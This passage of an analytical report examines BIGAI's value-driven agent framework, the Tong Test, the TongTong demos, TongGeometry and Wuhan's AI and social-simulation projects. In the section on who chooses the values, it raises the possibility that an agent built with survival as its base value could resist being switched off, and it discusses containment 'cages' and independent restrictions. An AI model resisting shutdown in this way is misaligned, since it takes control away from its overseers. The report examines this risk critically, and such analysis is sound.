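| Wipe up the milk | Tidiness | 5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Reach the toy with a stool | Play | 6 | 0.75 | 2 |
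| Do nothing | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose both values have a weight of 1. Wiping up the milk scores 1 × 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5. Reaching the toy scores 1 × 6 × 0.75 − 2 = 2.5. The agent cleans the floor first. There is then no more tidiness to gain, so the toy has the highest score and the agent goes to fetch it, without having been instructed to do either task.

If the weight on play doubles, the toy scores 2 × 6 × 0.75 − 2 = 7, while the milk still scores 3.5. The agent's knowledge hasn't changed, but it now climbs up for the toy and leaves the milk.

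A change in knowledge can reverse the choice again. If the agent notices that the stool wobbles and lowers its estimated chance of success to 0.4, the toy's score falls to 2.8 and the agent switches back to the milk.

In the final case, both weights are 1 again, the stool is steady, and there is now a small child stretching toward the shelf. The agent initially assigns equal probability to the child wanting the toy and only playing. It assigns an 80 percent chance that a child who wanted the toy would stretch like this, and a 20 percent chance that a child who was only playing would. Bayes' rule then gives an 80 percent chance that the child wants the toy. If helping is worth 10 points when the guess is right and nothing when it is wrong, the expected gain is 8. With a weight of 1 on helping, fetching the toy for the child scores 8 × 0.75 − 2 = 4, just above the milk's score.

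The arithmetic is easy because the example comes with a short list of tasks and a number for every gain. A real room could be changed in a vast number of ways, most of them pointless, such as moving each book one centimeter to the left. The agent has to think of the few changes that matter and estimate how good each would be. This ability is a large part of what people mean by common sense, and the scoring rule does not provide it.

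### TongSim, TongOS and TongPL

BIGAI trains its agents in a simulator because it would be expensive for a robot to learn about hazards such as wet floors and wobbly stools through real accidents. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built on Unreal Engine, which many video games use. The simulator's code is public. It contains 115 indoor scenes, including homes, shops and cafes, and a connected town with schools, hospitals and traffic. Agents and human users can interact with objects in 28 ways, and people can enter the simulation in virtual reality.

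Professional designers arranged the first rooms by hand. To produce more, a program splits existing homes into rooms, joins the rooms at the doorways in new combinations, moves the furniture slightly and swaps some objects for others of the same kind. Designers then remove results that make no sense. This gives an agent more variety, but the new rooms are built from the same parts, so doing well in them is weaker evidence of generality than doing well in an unfamiliar real kitchen.

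The simulator can also give researchers exact information about a scene, such as each object's outline and category, which is useful for checking an agent's answers. But if the agent receives this information directly, it doesn't have to work out what it is seeing, which Zhu considers one of the hard parts.

Sun and colleagues control the simulator's background characters with a mix of fixed rules and large language models. This is sensible, since the characters only need to talk and behave plausibly. But it means that BIGAI, whose director rejects language models as the route to AGI, uses them to populate the world where its own agents can learn.

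The institute's other software is harder to assess. BIGAI's brochure describes TongOS as an operating system for agents that divides work among cloud servers, local computers and devices. TongOS treats intentions, values and tasks as basic elements, much as an ordinary operating system treats files and programs. TongPL is a programming language for building agents that find their own tasks and break them into steps. TongTong's prototype runs on both.

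The brochure bases TongPL on a theory of *xin* (心, heart or mind) and *li* (理, principle or reason), two terms from Chinese philosophy. V is the *xin* that drives the agent, and U is the *li* that it must understand. The brochure explains the ideas behind the language but includes no specification or sample programs that would let an outside engineer judge whether TongPL makes anything easier.

### How the Tong Test works

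The Tong Test is BIGAI's scale for measuring agents. Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed list of tasks can establish generality, because if 100 tasks are not enough, there is no clear reason 101 would be. Their platform is meant to generate new tasks endlessly by choosing a starting scene and a desired result, as in the formula for T.

The test covers five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, movement, and learning. It also covers values, which run from survival through emotional and social needs to the good of the group. Each of the six has five levels, L1 to L5. The researchers based the ability levels on milestones in child development, experts' judgments and the way AI has progressed so far. A chart in BIGAI's brochure matches the levels to ages:

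| Level | Age of a child |
|---|---|
| L1 | Birth to 6 months |
| L2 | 6 to 12 months |
| L3 | 1 to 2 years |
| L4 | 2 to 4 years |
| L5 | 4 to 6 years |

To reach a level in one ability, an agent must complete tasks that represent that level. Most tasks need several abilities at once. Peng and colleagues suggest that cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning. The agent's score in each area is the highest level it can manage, so the result is six scores instead of a single pass mark.

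Testing values requires a different method, because an instruction would give the answer away. The examiners put the agent in a room without giving it a goal and watch what it does. If a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table, an agent that values safety should move it. Other scenes include a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor next to spilled coffee, and a small child who asks for sharp scissors.

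These scenes test whether a system that knows a cup will fall does anything about it, which most AI benchmarks ignore. It is still hard to tell whether an agent is acting on values or repeating its training, particularly as Peng and colleagues allow the same kinds of scene for both training and testing. They would generate new versions for each test, which prevents an agent from memorizing a room but not from learning that moving cups to the middle of tables scores well.

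The scores are also harder to interpret because the platform can use built-in models to supply any of the abilities that a system lacks. A language model without a body could then take a test of movement, but its result would partly reflect BIGAI's software. Published scores would need to state which abilities the platform supplied.

A machine at L5, the top level, would resemble a child of about kindergarten age in the areas the test covers. That would be impressive evidence of a rounded, self-directed agent, but the machine would still be well short of AGI in the usual sense.

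In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, said that standard environments and tests are useful for work in progress, as long as nobody treats them as definitive measuring devices. He said general intelligence is not a precisely defined quantity like temperature. That seems the right way to treat the Tong Test, since BIGAI chose its abilities and levels based on its own theory of intelligence.

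### What is new in the design?

Much of the CUV framework resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. There, "value" has a technical meaning. The value of a state *s* under a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, is the total reward the program can expect from then on:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each *r* is a reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Peng and colleagues say the values they propose are different because they do not depend on a particular task. An agent can prefer tidiness to mess whatever its task, while a program that learns chess has values only for chess positions.

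BIGAI's approach differs from most reinforcement learning in practice, but less so in its mathematics. A designer could give a reinforcement learning program rewards for tidiness, safety and companionship, and run it in a simulated town without assigning it a task. Other researchers have already built programs that explore out of curiosity, and Peng and colleagues cite the results as promising. BIGAI adds a proposal about which values to include, in what order they should develop, and how they lead to explicit tasks that a person could inspect.

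The idea of one architecture for a whole mind is older still. Soar and ACT-R, two research programs that began in the 1970s and 1980s, combine memory, rules and goals in a single system. Soar also creates its own subgoals when it gets stuck. BIGAI's agent differs mainly in that its skills use trainable neural networks and its values are supposed to grow. Like Zhu, Brachman and Levesque (2021) want a system to have drives as well as knowledge. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, they argue that separate pieces of commonsense knowledge will never produce common sense, and that researchers should study it in a complete system with a history, goals and desires.

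World models, which BAAI and many companies are now developing, partly overlap with U, and V adds a way to rank the futures they predict. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a similar design in 2022, with a world model, a built-in measure of discomfort and a module that configures the others for each task.

Most of CUV's parts are therefore familiar, but their combination is more distinctive, especially the idea that an agent's values should expand from its own needs to those of other people and then society, and that examiners should grade this growth alongside the agent's skills.

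The framework is broad enough to describe nearly any agent, so it is useful for comparing agents, but it cannot show that BIGAI's kind will work better. He and colleagues say it can unify most existing ways of learning, with image recognition as a skill in U and reinforcement learning as part of C. By the same reasoning, a language model with tools would fit too, with its general abilities as U, the preferences it learned from human feedback as V, and the software that decides when to use a tool as C.

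Zhu might not see this as a fault. In his interview with Tencent Technology, he divided AGI research into philosophy, mathematical frameworks, models, algorithms and execution, and said that most of the industry worked only on the last two. CUV is a mathematical framework. But a framework eventually has to lead to working algorithms, and most of the difficulty may be in that step.

### Who chooses the values?

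The agent's first values have to come from its designers, because it cannot learn what to want until something makes it pay attention. After that, He and colleagues say, it can develop values on its own or by copying more experienced agents, as children copy their parents. Peng and colleagues suggest setting some values directly, such as a high value on human safety, and adjusting others through human feedback. Using feedback is close to what developers already do with language models and has similar problems, since people disagree and can reward an answer that only looks good.

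The order of development also raises a safety problem. V₀ starts with the agent's own needs, and in the Tong Test the lowest level of value is survival. That makes sense for a child, but a strong wish to survive could give a powerful machine a reason to resist being switched off. Peng and colleagues want separate systems, independent of the agent's own values, to restrict what it does. In the Science feature, Zhu proposed starting agents in a "cage" and relaxing the limits as they prove safe. He also argued that people will find an agent easier to control if they can inspect its architecture. This is one of the better arguments for the design, provided that the parts people can inspect are the ones that determine the agent's behavior.

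These proposals don't settle whose values the agent should have. Peng and colleagues want it to follow the values of "human society" rather than those of particular people or organizations, but societies differ. The highest values that He and colleagues list include democracy, civilization and the rule of law, which all appear in the Communist Party's official list of 12 "core socialist values". They may have chosen these words simply because they are familiar, but a Chinese official and a foreign engineer could both approve of the list and expect very different behavior. Zhu goes further in a conference abstract and says that morality and social norms emerge from the framework itself. If they do, they must still depend on the values the agent starts with and the society it learns from.

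### Can the parts grow together?

An agent that keeps an explicit map of causes has far more possible maps to consider as its world gets bigger. Three variables can form 25 different causal maps without loops, five can form 29,281, and ten can form more than four billion billion. A kitchen has hundreds of things that can change. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2020 that exact methods had been practical only for a handful of variables. They suggested that a machine should, like people, consider only reasonable causes and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

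The agent then needs to know which causes are reasonable. Engineers may never finish writing that knowledge in by hand, but an agent that learns it from experience may need a great deal of data after all. Language models have an advantage here because they pick up a rough sense of what is reasonable from billions of sentences, without anyone listing the rules.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote in 2019 that methods that rely on more computing power have repeatedly beaten those that rely on human knowledge of a subject, in chess, speech and vision. Zhu replies that an architecture is not a list of facts, and that evolution also had to produce an architecture before a crow could learn from a few passing cars. To show that he is right, BIGAI would need an agent that keeps improving as its world gets larger, without engineers adding new pieces by hand each time.

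## What has BIGAI's approach achieved so far?

BIGAI has not yet shown an agent that keeps improving in this way. Its prototype, TongTong, has gone through three public versions since January 2024. The institute says the latest one matches a child of five or six, but its own researchers designed the scale used for that comparison and do not appear to have published the scores. The evidence is better for some of BIGAI's other work, especially a geometry program that solved 30 out of 30 olympiad problems. Much of that work depends on language models, and none of it tests BIGAI's most distinctive idea, that an agent can find its own tasks because it has values.

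### TongTong from 2024 to 2026

BIGAI unveiled TongTong, a simulated girl, at an exhibition in Beijing on 28 and 29 January 2024, according to The Star's *Award-winning AI scientist who left US for China* (2024). Visitors could interact with TongTong. If staff programmed it to like tidiness, it would straighten a crooked picture frame, fetch a stool if the frame was too high, and wipe up spilled milk, according to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing*. BIGAI claimed in a video that TongTong "has her own joy, anger and sorrow".

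In April the institute took TongTong to the Zhongguancun Forum, where it showed the milk scene on video, according to Xinhua's *China embraces AI boom, diverse application scenarios* (2024). BIGAI's brochure also lists a live demonstration there on 27 April. Yuan (2024), in *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event*, quotes an employee who said that lowering TongTong's "fullness" would make it look for food and raising its "tidiness" would make it pick up bottles. The forum named TongTong one of its ten most important achievements, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024).

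These scenes fit BIGAI's theory, because changing the agent's values changes its behavior without a new instruction. But the characters in The Sims, a computer game from 2000, also look for food when hungry and wash when dirty, using actions the game's designers had prepared. TongTong would be a clear advance if it found useful tasks that its designers had not prepared, but the demonstrations don't show whether it did.

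Yuan also reports that TongTong's daily training used no more than 10 A100s, Nvidia chips from 2020. That is a tiny amount of computing, and it would support Zhu's case for small data if it covered everything TongTong had learned. But the figure may not include the computing used to train any ready-made models inside the system.

BIGAI presented TongTong 2.0 at the same forum on 29 March 2025. Global Times (2025) reports that TongTong's cognitive abilities had risen from the level of a two- or three-year-old to that of a five- or six-year-old. In 2024, however, the institute had put the first version at three or four, so the lower starting age given in 2025 makes the gain look about a year larger. In *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End*, Yin, Lu and Li (2025) describe better reasoning and conversation and more realistic behavior. The researchers expected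 TongTong to fully reach a six-year-old's level by late 2025.

Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2026, still with a claimed age of five to six. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (He, 2026) reports that it kept to consistent values through long conversations and displayed each step of its reasoning. Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, said this made its decisions traceable and fundamentally avoided the "hallucinations" of large models. Visible steps make mistakes easier to find but do not prevent them, since a program can reason clearly from a false premise.

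TongTong 3.0 can also use a browser to look for books and videos to learn from, according to Fan Lifeng, a researcher at the institute. This makes it more independent than a program that depends on its developers for lessons. It also means TongTong now learns partly from the same kind of material as the models Zhu criticizes.

| Version | Setting | What BIGAI showed or described | Claimed age |
|---|---|---|---|
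| First, January and April 2024 | Exhibition and Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing | Tidying, cleaning and looking for food after staff changed its drives | 3–4 |
| 2.0, March 2025 | Zhongguancun Forum | Better reasoning, conversation and behavior | 5–6 |
| 3.0, March 2026 | Zhongguancun Forum | Consistent values in conversation, visible reasoning, learning from books and videos | 5–6 |

The 2026 forum also recognized TongBrain (通脑), which BIGAI calls the core engine for robots, as a major achievement. According to the brochure, TongBrain has a decision center that interprets the scene and chooses what to do, and a control system that moves the robot's body. It is supposed to let a physical robot choose its actions on the basis of values, as TongTong does in simulation. The brochure gives no success rates for TongBrain. It would be useful to know what share of unfamiliar household jobs a robot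 finishes with TongBrain, and what share the same robot finishes with another company's software.

### How BIGAI arrived at "five to six"

The brochure attributes the age to "a large number of comparison tests" on a platform based on developmental psychology, evidently the Tong Test. Peng and colleagues, who designed the test, came from BIGAI and Peking University and included Zhu and Fan. They therefore work with the people who build the agent, or build it themselves. Tencent Technology said that TongTong had reached the level only in "some" abilities, by the team's own measure.

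BIGAI published the reasoning behind the test in a journal article in August 2023, before TongTong's debut. A book on the same subject followed in 2024, before version 2.0. Neither could have reported scores for the versions that supposedly reached the age of five. BIGAI says the test has nearly 100 specialized tasks and more than 50 general ones, but it has not made clear how many TongTong passed, how often, or whether any real children attempted them.

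The test gives six separate scores, so a single age also hides the differences between them. An agent could converse like a five-year-old but move like a two-year-old. Even top scores on all six would cover only the tasks in the test, while a real five-year-old can also recognize a face in a crowd, put on a coat and play a game that another child has just made up.

Another problem is that the scale stops at L5, which corresponds to ages four to six. If TongTong had already reached that level, it could improve a great deal without getting a higher score. This may partly explain why its age did not change between 2025 and 2026.

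Other researchers could examine BIGAI's public simulator, but to repeat the rating they would also need TongTong itself, the exact tasks and the scoring rules. Until BIGAI provides these, "five to six" is best read as the developers' estimate.

### TongGeometry

BIGAI's best-documented success is a program that proposes and solves geometry problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on 26 January 2026, and China Daily (2026) lists BIGAI and several Peking University institutes as its joint developers. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a preprint co-authored by Zhu, had described the system just over a year earlier.

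Many geometry proofs require adding something, such as a point or line, that is not in the original diagram. This is called an auxiliary construction. For example, to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, it helps to draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The proof is routine after that, but thinking of the line is hard because there are endless points and lines to choose from.

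TongGeometry combines a symbolic engine with two language models. The engine starts from the known facts and applies the rules of geometry until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, one model suggests a construction and the other estimates how many steps would remain. The engine then tries again with the construction added to the diagram. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the engine has to derive every step.

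To train the two models, the researchers had the system explore geometry by itself. It ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days and produced 6.7 billion problems that need an auxiliary construction, 4.1 billion of them symmetric. The researchers used 196 existing olympiad problems to guide the search toward interesting diagrams.

The table below shows how many problems each system solved with a limit of 90 minutes per problem. AlphaGeometry is Google DeepMind's system, published in 2024.

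| System | 30 IMO problems | 225 olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| Average IMO gold medalist | 25.9 | Not available |
| TongGeometry, symbolic engine only | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry without the model that estimates remaining steps | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry, complete | 30 | 183 |

This is a strong result, especially given the hardware. TongGeometry solved each IMO problem within 38 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and one gaming graphics card, while AlphaGeometry needed 246 cores and four larger cards to stay within the time limit. The larger set of 225 problems is slightly weaker evidence because the researchers drew it from the same pool that had guided their search, although they kept those problems out of the training data.

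The system can also create problems. Before two competitions in 2024, a former IMO gold medalist and a member of China's national team helped pick ten of its problems. The organizers of a Beijing contest that feeds into the national team used one as their only geometry question, and an American olympiad shortlisted two. People outside BIGAI made these selections, but there is no comparable outside judgment of the age claimed for TongTong.

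Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TongGeometry often fails when a proof needs several new points. It also cannot read ordinary exam questions until someone translates them into the system's geometric language. Peking University (2026) reports the developers' claim that TongGeometry beat its American competitors in less than half the time, but those competitors were systems from 2024. The field had advanced by the time of the 2026 announcement, and within a few months an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős.

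TongGeometry supports one of Zhu's beliefs well, because explicit rules made the proofs reliable and neither of the language models working alone solved any IMO problems. But it is a poor example of "small data, big task", because it learned from billions of examples to do one narrow job, which is close to what Zhu and his coauthors criticized in 2020.

### Seeing rooms and moving through them

Other BIGAI researchers work on programs that understand three-dimensional space. *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (2023) introduced LEO, which extends a language model to objects and rooms. LEO takes in a picture from the agent's position and a 3D scan of its surroundings. Training first links the scans to language, then teaches the model to follow instructions. The researchers produced some of the training text by giving a language model a graph of each scene and asking it to write descriptions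 and dialogue.

LEO relied on another program to separate the scan into objects, so mistakes there carried through to its answers. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEO-VL*, start with ordinary images that also record distance. They place the visual features in a 3D grid of small boxes, then combine each vertical column of boxes into a single token:

g(x, y) = (1/C) Σ R(z) v(x, y, z)

Here *v* holds the features of one box, *R(z)* marks its height, and *C* is the number of occupied boxes in the column. A table and the lamp on it can therefore share a token, and the height marking helps the model distinguish which is on top. Sharing tokens cut the number needed for a scene to about a third.

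A language model then answers questions about the room by predicting the next token. Huang and colleagues trained it on more than 700,000 examples of description, question answering, planning and dialogue. They report the best results so far on several standard tests, including SQA3D, which asks questions from a particular position in a room. They also found that adding low-quality questions made the model worse, which gives some support to Zhu's view that more data is not always better. Zhu is also an author of this paper. LEO-VL is still a language model, but it has better information about the room.

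UniFP, BIGAI's work on robot control, trains one controller to manage both position and force. Most robot arms aim for a position, which works badly when the robot has to push a door or wipe a board, because a small error can make it press too hard or lose contact. The controller, which does not use a language model, learned by trial and error in simulation. It estimates force from the robot's own movements, without a force sensor. According to the brochure, the paper won the best-paper award at CoRL, a robot-learning conference, and BIGAI's whole-body control won a gold medal at a humanoid robot competition. These skills are useful for controlling a body, but they come from standard reinforcement learning and do not depend on Zhu's theory of values.

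### A language model that sets its own tasks

BIGAI researchers also contributed to *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, a Tsinghua-led project that trained language models without any problems written by people. The same model invents small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will print or what input would produce a certain output, and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so people don't have to.

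The proposer has to find puzzles of the right difficulty. If *s* is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, the proposer's reward is:

reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and no reward for one that the solver always or never gets right. It is therefore trained to propose problems that are difficult but possible, and the solver improves by practicing on them. The trained models did better overall at coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

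Zhu is not an author of this work, which is in tension with his criticism that language models lack the drive to create their own tasks. Here a language model created its own tasks and learned from them. He could answer that the researchers had defined the few kinds of puzzle it could create, and that the model had no reason to care about them beyond its reward. Both points are fair, but they also apply to a simulated child whose engineers decide how much it likes tidiness.

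### How far BIGAI has moved from Zhu's doctrine

| Work | Uses a language model? | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| TongGeometry | Yes, to suggest constructions and estimate progress | Reasoning with rules, within one subject |
| LEO and LEO-VL | Yes, as the main reasoning program | Understanding of rooms and objects |
| UniFP | No | Control of a robot's movement and force |
| Absolute Zero | Yes, it trains one | Self-generated practice in coding |
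| TongTong | Not clear | Values and self-generated tasks |

TongTong's position in this table matters most. The brochure describes TongTong as a combination of neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic. Under that description, a language model could produce its conversation or even suggest its tasks. If one does, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2024 came from BIGAI's design and how much from better language models.

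BIGAI's researchers also spend a good deal of time studying language models. In 2024, the national key laboratory that BIGAI runs with Peking University listed among its results a way to measure the models' values, a comparison of how well models and people reason about other minds, and a test using very long documents, on which several models scored below 40 percent. These studies are consistent with Zhu's position, since critics need to examine what they criticize, but building LEO-VL on a language model comes closer to departing from it.

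Zhu claims only that language models cannot become AGI by themselves, so using one as a skill inside a larger system does not contradict his view. But most of BIGAI's published successes are in skills. The cognitive architecture and growing values that are supposed to distinguish its approach from language models alone have so far appeared mainly in demonstrations of TongTong.

### Science magazine and the mayor's report

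BIGAI's brochure cites two features in Science, from March and September 2025, as signs of recognition. The first, in which Zhu compared AGI to a crow, was sponsored content supported by BIGAI and Peking University. The second is about a social simulator in Wuhan. Peking University's copy says TongTong has "grown" from a curious three-year-old to a six-year-old who can negotiate. That copy doesn't name a sponsor, but the feature also reads like promotion, since it quotes only Zhu and one of his collaborators and contains no test results. Neither feature is a research paper or adds evidence for TongTong's age.

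The brochure is also inconsistent about when Beijing's government work report mentioned TongTong, giving 2024 in Zhu's biography and 2025 in two other places, one of which specifies January. The later date is much more likely, because the mayor delivers the report each January and reviews the previous year, and TongTong did not appear in public until the end of January 2024. A mention in 2025 would therefore have covered the city's achievements in 2024.

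### Products and companies

BIGAI says it has demonstrated its technology in more than 20 industries. Its brochure gives these results, among others:

- At a branch of Peking University People's Hospital, an agent that monitors health and safety gives warnings with 95 percent accuracy.
- Teachers at more than 100 schools prepare lessons 40 percent more efficiently.
- In six aluminum plants, software recognizes the sound of a leak more than 90 percent of the time.
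- An AI learning service for China Telecom has more than 1.48 million users.
- An industrial park in Shandong gets about 13 percent more of its electricity from its own small grid.

All of these figures come from BIGAI, which does not explain how they were measured. The 95 percent figure could be excellent or useless, depending on how often the system raises false alarms. A 40 percent saving on lesson plans is believable, but any good language model can help teachers with those. The brochure presents several of these products as TongTong doing different jobs. It does not show that a leak detector needs a simulated child's values, and a specialized sound classifier could probably do the same work.

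The brochure also promotes several related companies, with figures for investors. DMAI (暗物智能), which has raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), builds and runs computing centers and sells AI services. A robotics company, 德塔智能, has raised over 100 million yuan and values itself at 1.5 billion yuan before new investment. It plans to supply robot makers with a "brain" that uses TongBrain. A chip company, 通智芯片, has raised nearly 100 million yuan for what it calls the world's first chip designed for AGI. Other companies work on robots' faces and sense of touch.

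These sums suggest that investors see a market, especially in robots, but they provide little evidence about whether Zhu's theory is correct. The company that has raised the most sells computing power, even though Zhu warns that China could waste money on computing centers. Independent evidence of commercial success is scarce. In July 2026 Tencent Technology wrote that TongTong had not yet established a working business model, and left open whether Zhu's approach was a far-sighted technical judgment or an unproven academic bet.

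### Is it too early to judge?

Zhu responds that original research can take five or ten years and that investors rarely wait that long. BIGAI opened in late 2020, so it is still within that range. His supporters could reasonably ask for more than ten years, since neural networks took decades of research before they became the dominant approach to computer vision after 2012. A reviewer in 2005 might have shut the field down for lack of results.

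If BIGAI's research is at an early stage, that is a good reason to keep funding it, but a weaker defense of what the institute already claims. BIGAI has announced an AI with the mind of a six-year-old, so it can't wait another decade to provide the evidence.

The TongGeometry paper removed one part of its system at a time and reported how many problems the rest could solve. BIGAI could test TongTong properly in the same way, by switching off its values, its causal model or any language model it contains, then putting it in homes that another laboratory has designed. The main comparison should be with a language-model agent that has the same tools and a short written list of the same preferences. Five-year-old children could also try the same tasks.

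TongTong would provide strong evidence for BIGAI's approach if it found more of the things worth doing than the rival did, with much less training, and kept its lead as the homes became larger and stranger. Success on a real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would be even stronger evidence. If the rival did as well when given a paragraph of instructions, or if TongTong behaved much the same without its value system, the theory would have lost its main practical advantage. A failure by TongTong alone would be less decisive because the engineering could be at fault, but Zhu would then need to say what result he expects and by when.

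## Is Wuhan a test site for AGI?

TongTong learns in a simulated home. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, CSET analysts Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) argue that a related project is using a whole city, Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China, as the test bed for an alternative route to AGI, and that the organizations behind it hope to extend it across the country. Wuhan has the institutes, the computers and a simulator of one of its districts, but there is very little public evidence that an AI there is becoming more general by taking part in city life.

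### The city as a teacher

CSET's argument depends on a feedback loop in which AI services used in Wuhan's factories, shops and public offices learn from what people do there, as well as from text on the internet. The improved AI then provides better services, which give it more to learn from. Hannas and colleagues call this "embodiment", although the AI is embedded in a city, or a close simulation of one, rather than in a robot. They add that the designers give the AI values that suit the Communist Party, to guide what it explores and does.

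They trace the effort to two projects in Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone, also known as Optics Valley. One brings AI to industry and research, and the other simulates society. They say the projects came together at a forum on AGI and social governance in October 2024.

### The platform, the model and the computers

In May 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), Huawei and the East Lake zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" as the basis for what Hannas and colleagues translate as "autonomously controllable AGI". In Chinese policy, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "autonomously controllable") usually describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, although the English sounds like a machine that governs itself. Huawei sells technology of this kind, and the platform's immediate purpose was to spread AI through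 local industry, science and commerce, so "general-purpose AI on Chinese hardware" is at least as natural a reading.

The platform's best-known product is Zidong Taichu (紫东太初), a large model that handles several kinds of data. CASIA and Huawei developed it with Wuhan AI Research, a CASIA-led institute that opened in December 2021 with plans for 200 researchers. The model first came out in 2021, and by late 2024 it had reached version 3.0, with a claimed 100 billion parameters.

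Zidong Taichu's developers say they are aiming for AGI. Hannas and colleagues think the developers' approach differs from Western work because a CASIA center connected with the model wants AI that is "evolvable" and suited to "open and complex environments". These website phrases are weak evidence of a new way of learning. Zidong Taichu is also a large generative model, so half of Wuhan's "alternative" route relies on the same technology as the main one. The analysts partly allow for this, since they describe the Wuhan approach as adding to large models.

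The model runs at the Wuhan AI Computing Center, which opened in May 2021 with 100 petaflops and had 400 by September 2024. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that is about as much as 400 Nvidia H100 chips provide, far fewer than the leading developers use. A supercomputing center next door serves aerospace, genome research and national defense, and China Mobile has a center in the city with a claimed 1,500 petaflops. Hannas and colleagues cite a projection of 30,000 petaflops for Wuhan in 2025 and, relying on a local newspaper, call this the highest concentration of computing power in any Chinese city. Beijing reported twice that amount at the end of 2025.

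By September 2024 the AI Computing Center had about 300 companies as customers. One research group uses Wuhan's computers to map where genes are active in tissue, and another uses them to interpret satellite images. A local newspaper headline compared buying the center's computing power to buying water, electricity and gas. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't support CSET's case, because renting chips to a genetics laboratory doesn't give the center the laboratory's knowledge of genetics.

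### Zhu's institute and its simulator

The second project, the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is closer to BIGAI's ideas. It dates from November 2022, and Song-Chun Zhu is its chief scientist. Its executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, used to be a professor of electrical engineering at Wright State University in Ohio. The city government approved the institute as an independent legal entity, according to Peking University's *PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence settles in Wuhan*. Its work includes "social governance", a broad Chinese term that covers public services, public safety and the handling of disputes. It is also supposed to incubate technology companies.

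The institute launched version 1.0 of its "large-scale social simulator" in October 2024. Zhu said it would let researchers run and repeat social experiments that are impossible in a real city. He also expected it to give early warnings and monitor the movement of people.

Version 1.0 uses de-identified data about 1.18 million people across 518 square kilometers, according to the institute. It has separate agents for individuals, organizations such as companies and schools, and government bodies. Each kind of agent has its own version of BIGAI's CUV design. Families and companies are supposed to form and change as the agents interact.

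### Trying out a policy on simulated people

A simulator from Tsinghua University, which CSET treats as a continuation of the Wuhan work, is much better documented. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents run on large language models. The speed tests used DeepSeek-V3.

Each simulated person has a profile, with details such as age, education and personality, and a memory of past events. The program also tracks the person's needs, attitudes and emotions, scoring six emotions from 0 to 10. The most pressing need leads to a plan. An agent that wants company, for example, might decide to meet a friend at a café, and a formula then gives the chance that someone at place *i* will choose place *j*:

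P_ij = (S_j / D_ij^β) / Σ_k (S_k / D_ik^β)

*S* is how attractive a place is, *D* is its distance, and β sets how strongly distance deters people. If β is 2, a café with an attractiveness of 10 that is 1 kilometer away scores 10, and one with an attractiveness of 20 that is 2 kilometers away scores 5, so the agent goes to the nearer café two-thirds of the time. Using a formula for this choice avoids a call to the language model.

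The agents live in a city model with real road maps, traffic, buses and taxis. It also has a simple economy with companies, taxes and banks, and a social network where a "supervisor" program can block messages or ban users. To keep the agents realistic, the city model makes them spend time and money on a trip across town, whatever the language model generates.

Researchers can test a policy by running the city with and without it and comparing the results. They can also interview the agents or send them questionnaires. The team reports five main experiments.

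| Subject | Simulated people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on gun control | Not stated | 52% became more extreme when they heard only their own side; 89% became more moderate when they heard only the other |
| Angry messages about a woman found in chains in Xuzhou | Hundreds | Suspending accounts slowed the messages more than cutting links between users |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month | Not stated | Spending rose and depression scores fell |
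| Hurricane Dorian in Columbia, South Carolina | 1,000 | The share of people traveling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered |
| Campaigns for low-carbon travel in Beijing | 200 | All six campaigns cut emissions; appeals to personal duty generally worked best |

The basic-income result resembles the result of a real trial in Texas, and the hurricane result follows the trend in real travel data, although the size and speed of the changes differed somewhat at the height of the storm. This is encouraging, but the language model was probably trained on text about people staying home in hurricanes. A correct forecast of an event that had not yet happened would be much stronger evidence.

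Averages can also hide mistakes about individuals. Xie and Qiu (2026), in *用大语言模型模拟人类被试*, argue that the way language models compress what they learn makes it hard for them to capture how people differ. A simulator with this weakness could make a policy that suits most residents look safe even though it would harm a few.

The connection between AgentSociety and Wuhan is also looser than CSET suggests. The paper's authors all work at Tsinghua, and its main text does not mention Wuhan. In August 2025 Li Yong of the Tsinghua team and Lü Peng, a vice president of the Wuhan institute, gave separate talks at the same forum. Lü distinguished simulation based on large models from simulation based on real social settings, according to the China Computer Federation's program, *Large-Scale Agent-Driven Social Simulation*. His example, apparently of the second kind, was the East Lake zone. But the Wuhan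 institute lists Tsinghua among its simulator's supporters, so the two projects may share people or ideas.
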